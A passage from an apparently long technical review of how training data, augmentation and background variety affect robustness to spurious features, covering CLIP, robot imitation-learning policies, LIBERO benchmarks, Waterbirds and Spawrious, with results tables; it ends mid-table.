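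To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network to match these images with their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the ordinary class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first network from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained model raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

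The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping a more varied set of images but removing most of the language. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the new tests. They trained another network on the same photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Neither the wording of the prompts nor contrastive training on ImageNet images explained CLIP's advantage.

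Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse training distribution. Their experiments are strong evidence that the choice of training images affects robustness, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because they compared ImageNet with Flickr photographs, which differ from it in many ways, and did not vary diversity on its own. ObjectNet is the only one of their tests that deliberately varies the background, and it also varies the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

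*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Wang and colleagues later found that stricter filtering and larger models narrowed the accuracy gap on CounterAnimal much more than extra data of the same kind did.

### Mixing sources

One possible way to improve the training distribution is to combine several sources. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources: Flickr (YFCC), two collections of captioned images from web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Wikipedia, Reddit (RedCaps) and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs.

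No source was best on every test. RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds are new, while Shutterstock did best on sketches. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Wikipedia's careful editing gave it no general advantage.

With the total fixed at 15 million pairs, a model trained on equal parts YFCC and LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Changing the proportions moved the result smoothly from one to the other, and the pattern was the same with all 30 million pairs. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave about the same robustness as training one model on the mixture, so a developer can estimate the effect of adding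 a source without retraining on all the data.

A linear model in the same paper explains both results. Each training example consists of its label ($+1$ or $-1$) multiplied by a direction $\theta$, plus noise. Two test sets have their own directions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and their own ratios of signal to noise, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. Nguyen and colleagues convert each accuracy to a score $z$ with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With enough data, the scores on the two tests are proportional:

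$$z_2 \approx \frac{\rho_2\cos\angle(\theta,\theta_2)}{\rho_1\cos\angle(\theta,\theta_1)}\, z_1.$$

More training data raises both accuracies but doesn't change the relationship between them, because the number of examples cancels out of the fraction. That relationship depends on the direction of the training data. Mixing two sources averages their directions, which gives a fraction between the original two.

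Mixing two sources of cow and seal images averages their biases. If scene and label agree in 95% of one source and 60% of the other, they agree in 77.5% of an equal mixture, which is less biased than the first source but more biased than the second. Mixing could improve on both if their biases were opposite, for instance if the second source showed cows mostly on beaches. Nguyen and colleagues found no such gain with their sources and tests. They recommended testing each source separately and taking more data from the best ones.

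They also proved, for their linear model, that filtering can improve a dataset. If an existing model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data, it can be used as a filter that favours the examples that agree with it. A new model trained on the result is more robust than the one trained on unfiltered data, though no more robust than the filter. LAION's makers did something like this when they used OpenAI's CLIP to discard poorly matched pictures and captions. The proof covers only an idealised version of that process, and a filter can also pass on its weaknesses. Models trained on CLIP-filtered data, for example, were easier to fool with written words.

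### Pre-training before a new task

Many developers take a network that someone else has pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one for their own task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked which properties of the pre-training dataset matter after fine-tuning. Their main task was iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs with 182 labels. They fine-tuned on about 129,000 photographs and tested on photographs taken on new days by the same cameras and on photographs from cameras absent from training. They averaged scores over species so that rare animals counted as much as common ones.

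| Property of the pre-training data | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 150,000 down to 5,000 | Large: 25,000 still helped, but 5,000 gave about the same result as no pre-training |
| Fineness of labels | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into as few as 5 | Moderate: even 5 classes were better than no pre-training |
| Subject | About 600,000 images of animals or of inanimate objects | None, although the task was to identify animals |
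| Number of classes | More classes or more images per class, 60,000 images in total | None |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each broad class, same total | None |
| Type of image | 150,000 images each from ImageNet, iNaturalist, an image generator and computer-drawn fractals | About equal for the first three, lower for fractals |

Quantity therefore mattered most, and diversity seemed to matter little. Fang and colleagues' seemingly opposite conclusion about size concerns the data that teaches a model its task, which Ramanujan and colleagues kept fixed while varying the pre-training data. The benefit of quantity also seems to level off. CLIP models pre-trained on between 15 million and 400 million pairs had about the same effective robustness on iWildCam as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

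Ramanujan and colleagues varied diversity by changing the number of subclasses in each class, such as the number of breeds in the class "dog". Backgrounds didn't count, so twelve breeds photographed on the same lawn would have been more diverse than four breeds in different places. Any link between an animal and a camera's background came from the iWildCam photographs used for fine-tuning, which the researchers didn't change. The result gives developers little reason to seek more subclasses for pre-training, but it doesn't show that varied scenes are useless. The researchers also note that repeating one image many times would not work, and that pre-training has no comparable effect on robustness in some other tasks.

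### Thirty-six models under six kinds of attack

The research above measures accuracy on new distributions. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured attack success instead, for 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were black-box and had no perturbation budget, so the changes could be obvious as long as a person could still recognise the object. They fell into six categories:

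- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent patterns of circles, like those in some online tests for telling people from bots;
- semi-transparent grids of nested polygons;
- objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto black or random-noise backgrounds;
- ImageNet-C, which adds 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five strengths;
- ImageNet-R, the paintings, sketches and other renditions mentioned above.

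For each model, they averaged the attack success rate (ASR) within each category and then across the six categories. ImageNet-R has no matching original photographs, so they estimated its ASR by comparing accuracy on the renditions with accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. When they tested this method on attacks that had originals, it underestimated the ASR by about three percentage points on average.

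Across all the models, the best fit to the number of training images $n$ was

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n.$$

For 1.2 million images this gives $55.53 - 3.16 \times 6.08 \approx 36\%$, and for 22 billion it gives $55.53 - 3.16 \times 10.34 \approx 23\%$. A roughly 18,000-fold increase in data therefore goes with a rate about 13 percentage points lower. Individual models vary much more, with rates from about 22% to 66% among those listed with 1.2 million training images.

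Even the 13 points may not be due to data, because developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets. The correlation between model size and dataset size was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together, with $m$ as the number of parameters:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} n - 12.53\,\log_{10} m.$$

On this fit, ten times as much data lowers attack success by about half a point, while a model ten times larger lowers it by 12.5 points. Increasing the training data from 1.2 million images to 22 billion without changing the model would lower attack success by only about two points.

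This estimate may be too low. Most of the models with the largest datasets resemble CLIP, and the researchers tested CLIP itself without training it on ImageNet's labels, whereas many models with less data had trained on exactly those labels. Comparing models of the same design avoids this problem. The table gives attack success rates, with the overall figures calculated from the six category averages:

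| Model | Training images (millions) | Parameters (millions) | Overall (%) | Background replaced (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 26 | 47.5 | 19.7 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2-S | 142 | 23 | 32.6 | 21.6 | 40.7 |
| DINOv2-G | 142 | 1,140 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 17.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP data | 400 | 428 | 27.1 | 23.4 | 9.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP data | 2,500 | 428 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 8.3 |
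| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 1,400 | 428 | 23.1 | 18.0 | 7.8 |
| SigLIP 2, large version | 22,000 | 1,136 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 4.0 |

Training on six times as much MetaCLIP data lowered the overall rate by 2.8 points, far more than the 0.4 points the joint fit predicts. But the DataComp model did slightly better than the larger MetaCLIP model with just over half as much data, so the choice of images also matters.

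DINOv2 had the lowest overall attack success rate. It learns from 142 million carefully selected images, without labels or captions. Attacks succeeded less often against DINOv2-G than against SigLIP 2, which had almost the same number of parameters and about 155 times as much training data. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that curation can matter more than volume. All four DINOv2 models had rates 9 to 15 points lower than the joint fit predicted. Curation is a plausible reason, but DINOv2 also uses a different training method, and no experiment separated the two. Model size also matters, since the smallest and largest DINOv2 models were trained on the same images but had very different rates.

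DINOv2's advantage did not extend to ImageNet-R, where SigLIP 2 did much better. Attack success also fell most steeply on ImageNet-R as datasets grew, probably because large web collections already contain many similar drawings and paintings. Blur and digital noise are rarer in such collections, and extra data helped less against them.

The category with replaced backgrounds, which used 2,055 photographs, is the closest to a test of unseen backgrounds. ResNet-50 did better in this category than CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 2.5 billion MetaCLIP images, although ResNet-50 was far easier to fool overall. The type of background mattered too. BEiTv2, another image model, failed on 9.8% of objects against black but on 61.1% against a smooth random texture. A version also fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet-21k collection failed on 10.8% and 23.9%. These tests show how a model performs when the usual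 background is removed, but not when the background suggests a different class, because neither black nor random texture does so.

The researchers applied only fixed or random changes to the images. They never searched, with the model's gradients or otherwise, for the change most likely to fool a particular model on a particular image, and they reported their fits without error bars. The fits are therefore weak evidence about accuracy under attacks limited to small perturbations. Separate research on such attacks has found that large amounts of good synthetic data improve adversarial training.

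### Fine-tuning on masked images

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested how well a defence works against attacks that were not in its training data. They fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, covering half of the training images with polygon masks at an opacity of 64 out of 255. The masks for the first copy used one pattern of nested triangles in one colour scheme, those for the second used the same pattern in two colour schemes, and those for the third used randomly chosen patterns in the same two schemes.

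All three resisted masks with shapes they had never seen. On masks made of five-sided and 20-sided polygons, attack success was below 16% for each, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. Changing the number of polygons, nesting more of them or rotating the mask made little difference. The training also helped against masks twice as opaque.

The resistance did not carry over as well to new colours. Attacks succeeded more often against the copy trained on one colour scheme when they used either of the other two schemes tested. All three copies did worse on a scheme that was new to all of them, though the two trained on more than one scheme suffered less. The copy trained on random patterns did best on masks whose colours and shapes were all new. Training on one pattern was enough to give some resistance to other shapes, but resistance to new colours required training on varied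 colours. The networks' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 80.0% to 75–77%.

The researchers also gave people and models a ten-class test with a difficult mask, to confirm that the pictures were still recognisable. At an opacity of 128, six people averaged 93.3%, the first fine-tuned copy of ResNet-50 scored 87.2% and the original scored 26.2%. The people saw only 25 pictures at each opacity, so the gap between them and the fine-tuned model is uncertain, but the much larger gap between the two models is clear.

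### Four ways of changing the training data, on both kinds of test

Most of these experiments measure either accuracy on new data or resistance to attack. Gokhale and colleagues measured both for four methods: adding training data from other sources, augmentation, debiasing (changing the training procedure so that the model relies less on spurious features), and filtering with AFLite. For classification tasks, AFLite trains many simple classifiers on small parts of the dataset and removes the examples they usually classify correctly, on the theory that easy examples are most likely to contain shortcuts. The researchers kept the hardest 10% of examples.

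They used three tasks. One was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In another, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The third was recognising digits, with handwritten MNIST digits as the original training set. For the language tasks, they tested robustness with automatic alterations such as swapped letters and synonyms. The figures are percentages:

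| Method | Inference, new data | Questions, new data | Digits, new data | Inference, altered text | Questions, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.7 | 32.9 | 46.0 | 79.7 | 59.5 |
| Added sources | 63.3 | 42.7 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 61.0 |
| Augmentation | 63.1 | 32.4 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| Debiasing | 63.4 | 34.3 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 60.6 |
| Filtering | 65.8 | 21.4 | 33.7 | 64.3 | 47.4 |

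On the inference task, filtering gave the highest accuracy on new data, a gain of 4.0 points, but the lowest on text altered to attack the model, a loss of 15.4 points.

The whole gain from filtering came from HANS, a test designed to catch models that judge two sentences by the words they share. On one part of HANS, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. Across the other test sets, filtering made almost no difference on average. It seems to have weakened the particular shortcut that HANS tests for.

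The filtered model seems to do worse on altered text mostly because it is worse at the task overall. Filtering lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences from 89.6% to 62.6%. The filtered model's accuracy on altered sentences was no lower, at 64.3%, so the alterations caused little or no further loss. A second attack, which keeps changing a sentence until the model makes a mistake, needed slightly fewer attempts on average, 51.1 instead of 53.6.

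On the other two tasks, filtering lowered both accuracy on new data and robustness to attack. Losing 90% of the examples explains only part of this. On digits, training on random samples of the same size gave better accuracy on new data than training on the filtered sets, so AFLite had removed examples that were more useful than average.

Adding sources helped on new data in every task, but by very different amounts. Five extra question-answering datasets raised accuracy by almost ten points on new questions but only 1.4 points on altered ones. Because these datasets made the training set both larger and more varied, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding a second set of handwritten digits barely helped the digit classifier on new data and did not improve its robustness to attack. Augmentation improved both, as one might expect, since the method used on digits creates examples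 by searching for changes that raise the model's loss. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether debiasing made the digit classifier more robust to attack.

One of the new digit sets, MNIST-M, places the digits on coloured photographic backgrounds. A network with standard training scored 58.1% on it, and adding the second set of handwritten digits raised this only to 59.8%, since those digits have plain backgrounds too. The debiasing method used for digits passes each training image through random filters, which change its colours and textures, and trains the network to give the same answer for every version. A network trained this way scored 87.7% without any new photographs.

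## Whether varied scenes help robots work against new backgrounds

Comparisons of already trained image models rarely isolate the effect of varied scenes, because the models also differ in size, training method and number of images. Robot-learning researchers often collect their own training data, so they can vary the number of places and keep the rest of the experiment the same.

A robot's policy is the program that determines its movements. In imitation learning, the policy learns from people demonstrating a task. Each moment of a demonstration is a training example, made up of the camera image, any written instruction and the person's movement. The usual method, behaviour cloning, is standard supervised training, with the movements as labels.

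A tablecloth, wall or camera position becomes a spurious feature when it consistently appears with particular movements in the demonstrations. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately created such a link. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, all from the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and 20 of putting a watermelon on the plate, all from the right camera with no tablecloth. They fine-tuned π0, a policy pre-trained on large robot datasets, on both sets. Then they put both fruits on the table and asked for the one demonstrated in the other scene. The robot's average score was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. People watching the videos gave a trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the scene instead of the instruction, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear.

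The demonstrations had shown only one fruit at a time, so the policy had never had to choose between two. That can't fully explain the result, because π0 also followed the camera in a related experiment where two bags were in view during every demonstration. In those demonstrations, only the camera position indicated which bag to pick up.

### More places or more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) measured how robots' performance in new places depends on the number of training places. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate two tasks: pouring from a bottle into a mug, and putting a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment, they used the same objects in 32 places and recorded 120 demonstrations in each, about 105 of which were usable. The researchers trained 21 policies for each task, varying the number of places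 and the share of demonstrations used. They tested each policy five times in each of eight new places. Testers scored every stage of the task without knowing which policy was running, and a perfect performance scored 1.

The first three rows of this table use about 850 demonstrations in total, and the last uses about 3,400:

| Training places | Demonstrations per place | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
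| 8 | About 105 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 16 | About 53 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 32 | About 26 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 32 | About 105 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over four times as many places raised both scores considerably. Quadrupling the demonstrations in 32 places did not improve the pouring score, though it helped somewhat on the mouse task. In another experiment, with 16 places and four sets of objects in each, a pouring policy trained on 200 demonstrations scored 0.76 and one trained on 6,400 scored 0.73.

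Lin and colleagues found that the gap to a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of the number of places or objects, $N$:

$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

A least-squares fit to their published scores, using all the demonstrations, gives these gaps:

| What was new in the test | What $N$ counts | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Training places | $1.18\,N^{-0.84}$ | $0.83\,N^{-0.47}$ |
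| Object | Training objects | $0.83\,N^{-0.70}$ | $0.83\,N^{-0.70}$ |
| Both | Places, each with its own object | $1.07\,N^{-0.58}$ | $1.26\,N^{-0.68}$ |

Doubling the number of places therefore cuts the gap by about 44% for pouring and 28% for the mouse task. Each formula is based on six data points and assumes that the gap can shrink to zero. The researchers used their formula to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task, with both place and object new, would take 1,191 place-object pairs, far more than the 32 they tested.

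They recommended recording about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. Policies trained this way on two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, were tested 40 times per task in new places with new objects, and succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, 36 successes out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts in the same place are not independent. For example, a pouring policy succeeded every time in four of the eight places but only twice in five attempts in another.

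This experiment gives stronger evidence that variety helps than the image-model comparisons do, because it changed the number of places while keeping the policy design and the total number of demonstrations the same. But a new place brings new lighting and clutter as well as a new background, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Each policy also had only one task, so the scene could not serve as a clue to which task to do. The scores therefore measure how well a policy handles unfamiliar scenes rather than how well it resists misleading ones.

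The policies needed pre-training as well as varied demonstrations. Their image encoder had been pre-trained with the DINOv2 method. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the same encoder from scratch on pouring demonstrations from 32 place-object pairs, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Smaller pre-trained encoders scored 0.66 and 0.81.

### Shortcuts from combining separate datasets

Policies that do many tasks usually learn from datasets that different laboratories collected separately. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment (OXE), has over a million recorded episodes. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that most had fewer than ten tasks. Only 165 of 182,158 task descriptions appeared in more than one sub-dataset. They also compared images using features from pre-trained encoders, and found that images within a sub-dataset were much more alike than those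 in ordinary image collections and that the sub-datasets barely overlapped. In a simulator, three policies trained on OXE were told to put a spoon on a towel but picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

Combining sub-datasets can create a spurious correlation that none of them contains. If one laboratory films only bananas from the left and another films only watermelons from the right, the camera position reveals the fruit in the combined data. Xing and colleagues measured such links with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities tell you nothing about each other and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no objects or camera positions in common, it equals

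$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the total variety (entropy, in bits) of the objects and camera positions within the two sub-datasets. With one object and one position in each, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With four equally common objects and four equally common positions in each, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I} = 1/3$. The camera position still reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration came from, but that now narrows the choice to four objects instead of one.

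They also derived an upper limit for overlapping sub-datasets, which falls to zero when both contain the same objects and positions. The limit is correct only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both laboratories use both cameras and both fruits, but the first chooses the left camera 90% of the time and the banana 90% of the time, and the second does the same with the right camera and the watermelon. Then 82% of the combined data pairs the left camera with the banana or the right camera with the watermelon. Overlap therefore helps most when the proportions are also similar.

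The researchers tested the effect of variety in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They built pairs of sub-datasets, with each sub-dataset linking a range of camera angles to a set of object positions, and tested policies with the links swapped. Widening the two ranges of angles, or moving them closer together, took all three kinds of policy from complete failure to some success. The researchers had looked for the settings at which behaviour changed, so the results don't show how much variety an ordinary dataset needs.

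The success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero when each of ten tasks had its own camera angle, making ten angles instead of two. The extra variety did harm because it made the angle a better clue to the task, much as adding pictures of cows in snow, but none of seals in snow, would make snow a clue to "cow".

In a real-robot experiment, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations with two objects, each filmed from a different camera position. As one remedy, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. As another, they used an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other position.

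| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with camera positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera position each | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object from both positions | 0.00 | 75% |
| Plus generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object made the camera position less useful as a clue, even though it never appeared in the swapped tests. It also gave the policy more demonstrations, so part of the gain may come from having more data. There were ten trials per condition, so each row apparently covers 20 trials. The 95% intervals are roughly 8–42% without the third object and 53–89% with it, which is enough to show that it helped, but there are too few trials to say that it worked better than the generated views.

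In the tablecloth experiment, digitally swapping the fruits between scenes reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. The altered pictures also showed both fruits together, which the originals never did, so breaking the link between fruit and scene may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### New textures, lighting and camera positions

π0 is a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes in images and a written instruction and produces movements. Many such models succeed in over 90% of standard LIBERO tests. But as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out, those tests repeat the training tasks with only tiny changes in where objects start.

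Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models after changing one aspect of the simulation at a time. Their background test gave the walls, table or floor new textures. These are success rates for six of the models:

| Model | Standard (%) | New textures (%) | New lighting (%) | Moved camera (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 29.4 | 0.3 |
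| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 4.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 15.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 16.8 |

The ten models lost an average of 23 percentage points with new textures, 30 with new lighting and 62 with a moved camera. Losses from new textures ranged from 2.8 to 64.6 points. A camera on the robot's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT with lighting and camera changes but made little difference with new textures.

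The new textures were unfamiliar but, unlike the yellow tablecloth, did not point to a different task. A model could do well on this test and still follow a misleading background.

A small drop in success against a new background may also mean that the model is repeating a memorised movement. Zhou and colleagues removed the target object and found that the policy still reached for its usual place. When they moved objects, success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond a displacement of 0.2 simulator units, while the newer π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. Fei and colleagues found that success fell almost to zero when every image was black, so the models do use their cameras. But a model may see enough to start a familiar movement without recognising the object, so background scores need to be read alongside tests that move the object.

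Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories with varied scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with new textures, which had little room to improve, rose from 91.0% to 93.9%. The extra trajectories added quantity as well as variety. The same automated process produced both the trajectories and the tests, so the model had trained on changes similar to those in the tests.

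In results from 2026, a moved camera was still harder to handle than new textures or new lighting. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 94.1% with new textures, 86.8% with new lighting and 60.9% with a moved camera. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 93.3%, 98.3% and 69.7% respectively for a different model. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark runs each of its 1,076 background variants once. This leaves a margin of error of about 1.4 points on each texture score, so the 0.8-point difference between the two models is too small to rank them. These scores are far more precise than those from 20 or 40 attempts on a real robot, although simulated textures are a poorer substitute for real places.

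A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of disturbance but leaves out background textures. Seven models faced 22 disturbances, including shadows, blur, blocked views and delayed commands, and their success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Extra objects in the scene, the disturbance most like a background change, reduced success least. Models kept 78% of their normal success on average with extra objects, compared with 33% when something blocked part of the view.

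### Attacks through the scene

An attacker can also change what a robot sees by placing something in front of it. The patches in *When Alignment Fails* (2025) look like small objects that might be on a worktable, such as blocks or tools. The attacker uses the model's gradients to find the patch that moves the robot's action furthest from the correct one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a natural-looking patch that steers the robot towards an action the attacker chooses whenever the patch is in view. One version is a black-box attack, which only needs to query the model. *UniTexture* (2026) puts the pattern on the surface of an object and optimises it over many tasks, so that the same texture can disrupt all of them.

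These attacks search for a pattern that fools a particular policy. They don't start from a link in the training data, such as the one between the tablecloth and the banana, so a policy that had learned to ignore tablecloths could still be vulnerable. Small perturbations can also fool robots. *ADVLA* (2025) reports an attack success rate of nearly 100% with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, altering less than 10% of the image patches.

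## Altering training images to break the link with the background

Collecting pictures in many places takes time, and some pairings of object and scene are rare, so developers can instead edit the pictures they already have. Augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, with known correct labels, to the training set. It weakens a shortcut if it changes the spurious feature and keeps the core feature. For example, cutting a cow out of a photograph and pasting it onto a random scene changes the background but not the label, whereas mirroring the photograph leaves the cow on grass.

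*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes the ideal augmentation in causal terms. For each training example, the developer adds the version that would have existed if the spurious feature had been different, and keeps the label the same. The paper also describes a case where this does not make a classifier of written reviews robust.

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. If a developer replaced half the backgrounds with land or water chosen at random, that share would fall to 72.5%. Replacing all of them would bring it to 50%, so the background would no longer carry information about the label. In the simplified model of statistical skew described earlier, the background's weight would level off at about 1.5 with the original images, 0.5 with half the backgrounds replaced and zero with all of them replaced.

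### How background swapping works

Roder and Schweighofer automate the replacement with a method called Automated Background Swapping, or AutoBackSwap. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. A person marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the bird in 287 images, about 6% of the training set. This took one annotator just over four hours. A small network learns from these marks and finds the bird in all the training images.
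2. A program cuts out each bird, and an image generator fills the hole in the background. The program uses a strict threshold for the bird, so that little scenery comes with it, and a looser one for the hole, because the generator may redraw the bird if part of it remains.
3. During training, the program repeatedly picks a bird at random, rotates, resizes and moves it, and pastes it onto a random background. To choose the background, it first picks a class at random and then a scene from that class's images.
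4. The classifier learns from these composites by standard training, with the bird's label as the correct answer.

Picking the class first gives land and water about equal shares without background labels. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% for this rule, 93.8% for choosing by true background labels, and 93.1% for drawing from all scenes at random. Small differences are expected, because the background is unrelated to the bird under all three rules.

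### Waterbirds with and without the rare pairings

Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on the full Waterbirds training set, and again without the 240 images in which the background doesn't match the bird. The table gives averages over five runs. Overall accuracy is the unweighted share of test images classified correctly, so a classifier that used only the background would score 50%.

| Method | Worst group, all images (%) | Overall, all images (%) | Worst group, no rare pairings (%) | Overall, no rare pairings (%) |
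|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Standard training, heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

AutoBackSwap was only slightly better than last-layer retraining when all the images were available. Without the rare pairings, last-layer retraining had no balanced set to learn from and did worse than standard training. AutoBackSwap's score fell by less than one point because it creates the missing pairings. The pattern was similar with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. When the rare pairings were missing, AutoBackSwap scored 89.8% on the worst group, compared with 21.4% for standard training.

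Group DRO also depends on the rare pairings, because it can only minimise the loss on groups that appear in the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,\ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The algorithm gives more weight during training to groups with a high loss. If no training image shows a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, a rule based on the background has a low loss on every group in the training data, so reweighting the groups cannot correct it.

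Having images from every group is not always enough either. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO alone failed with large networks, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group. When they penalised large weights more strongly or stopped training early, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 10–40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. The 82.2% in the table is lower than the 91.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues listed for group DRO. Roder and Schweighofer used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may explain part of the difference.

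### Why heavy augmentation does not help

The heavy augmentation in the table combines random colour changes with MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another. When the training set had no rare pairings, this augmentation reduced the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 33.4% to 15.9%. Validation accuracy was about the same with and without the augmentation, so a general failure to learn the task does not explain the drop.

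Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these augmentations strengthen the bias towards the background, but they did not test this. Their suspicion is plausible given how the methods work. If MixUp blends 60% of a waterbird on water with 40% of a landbird on land, the label is also 60% "waterbird", so the scene still predicts the label. CutMix may do more harm, because the patch it copies from a waterbird picture can consist entirely of water yet still add to the "waterbird" share of the label.

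### Spawrious

Waterbirds has only two classes and two kinds of background. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, *Spawrious*, with four dog breeds and six backgrounds, such as snow, jungle and beach. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion and used a captioning model to discard those without a recognisable dog. The resulting 152,064 images form two types of test, with three versions of each.

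In the one-to-one versions, each breed mostly appears on its own background in training. That background appears in 97% of the breed's images in one training set and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share a single background. In one version, most bulldogs appear in jungle and most dachshunds on mountains in training, but all the bulldogs appear on mountains in testing.

In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share two others. The pairs swap backgrounds for testing. A model that used the background to choose the pair of breeds, and then the dog's appearance to choose between the two, would classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

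Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods. With a ResNet-50, average accuracy across the six versions of the dataset was 70.2% for standard training and 72.6% for group DRO. CORAL did best, at 77.5%. It makes the statistics of the learned features similar across the two training sets. Every method scored 98–99% on new images with the training backgrounds. Each breed has the same number of images, so balancing the classes cannot remove the problem.

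Roder and Schweighofer later measured worst-group accuracy on the same test. They took the difficulty names from the dataset's published code, which assigns the many-to-many names differently than the *Spawrious* paper does. CLIP, in the last row, was not trained on the task.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
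|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 31.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
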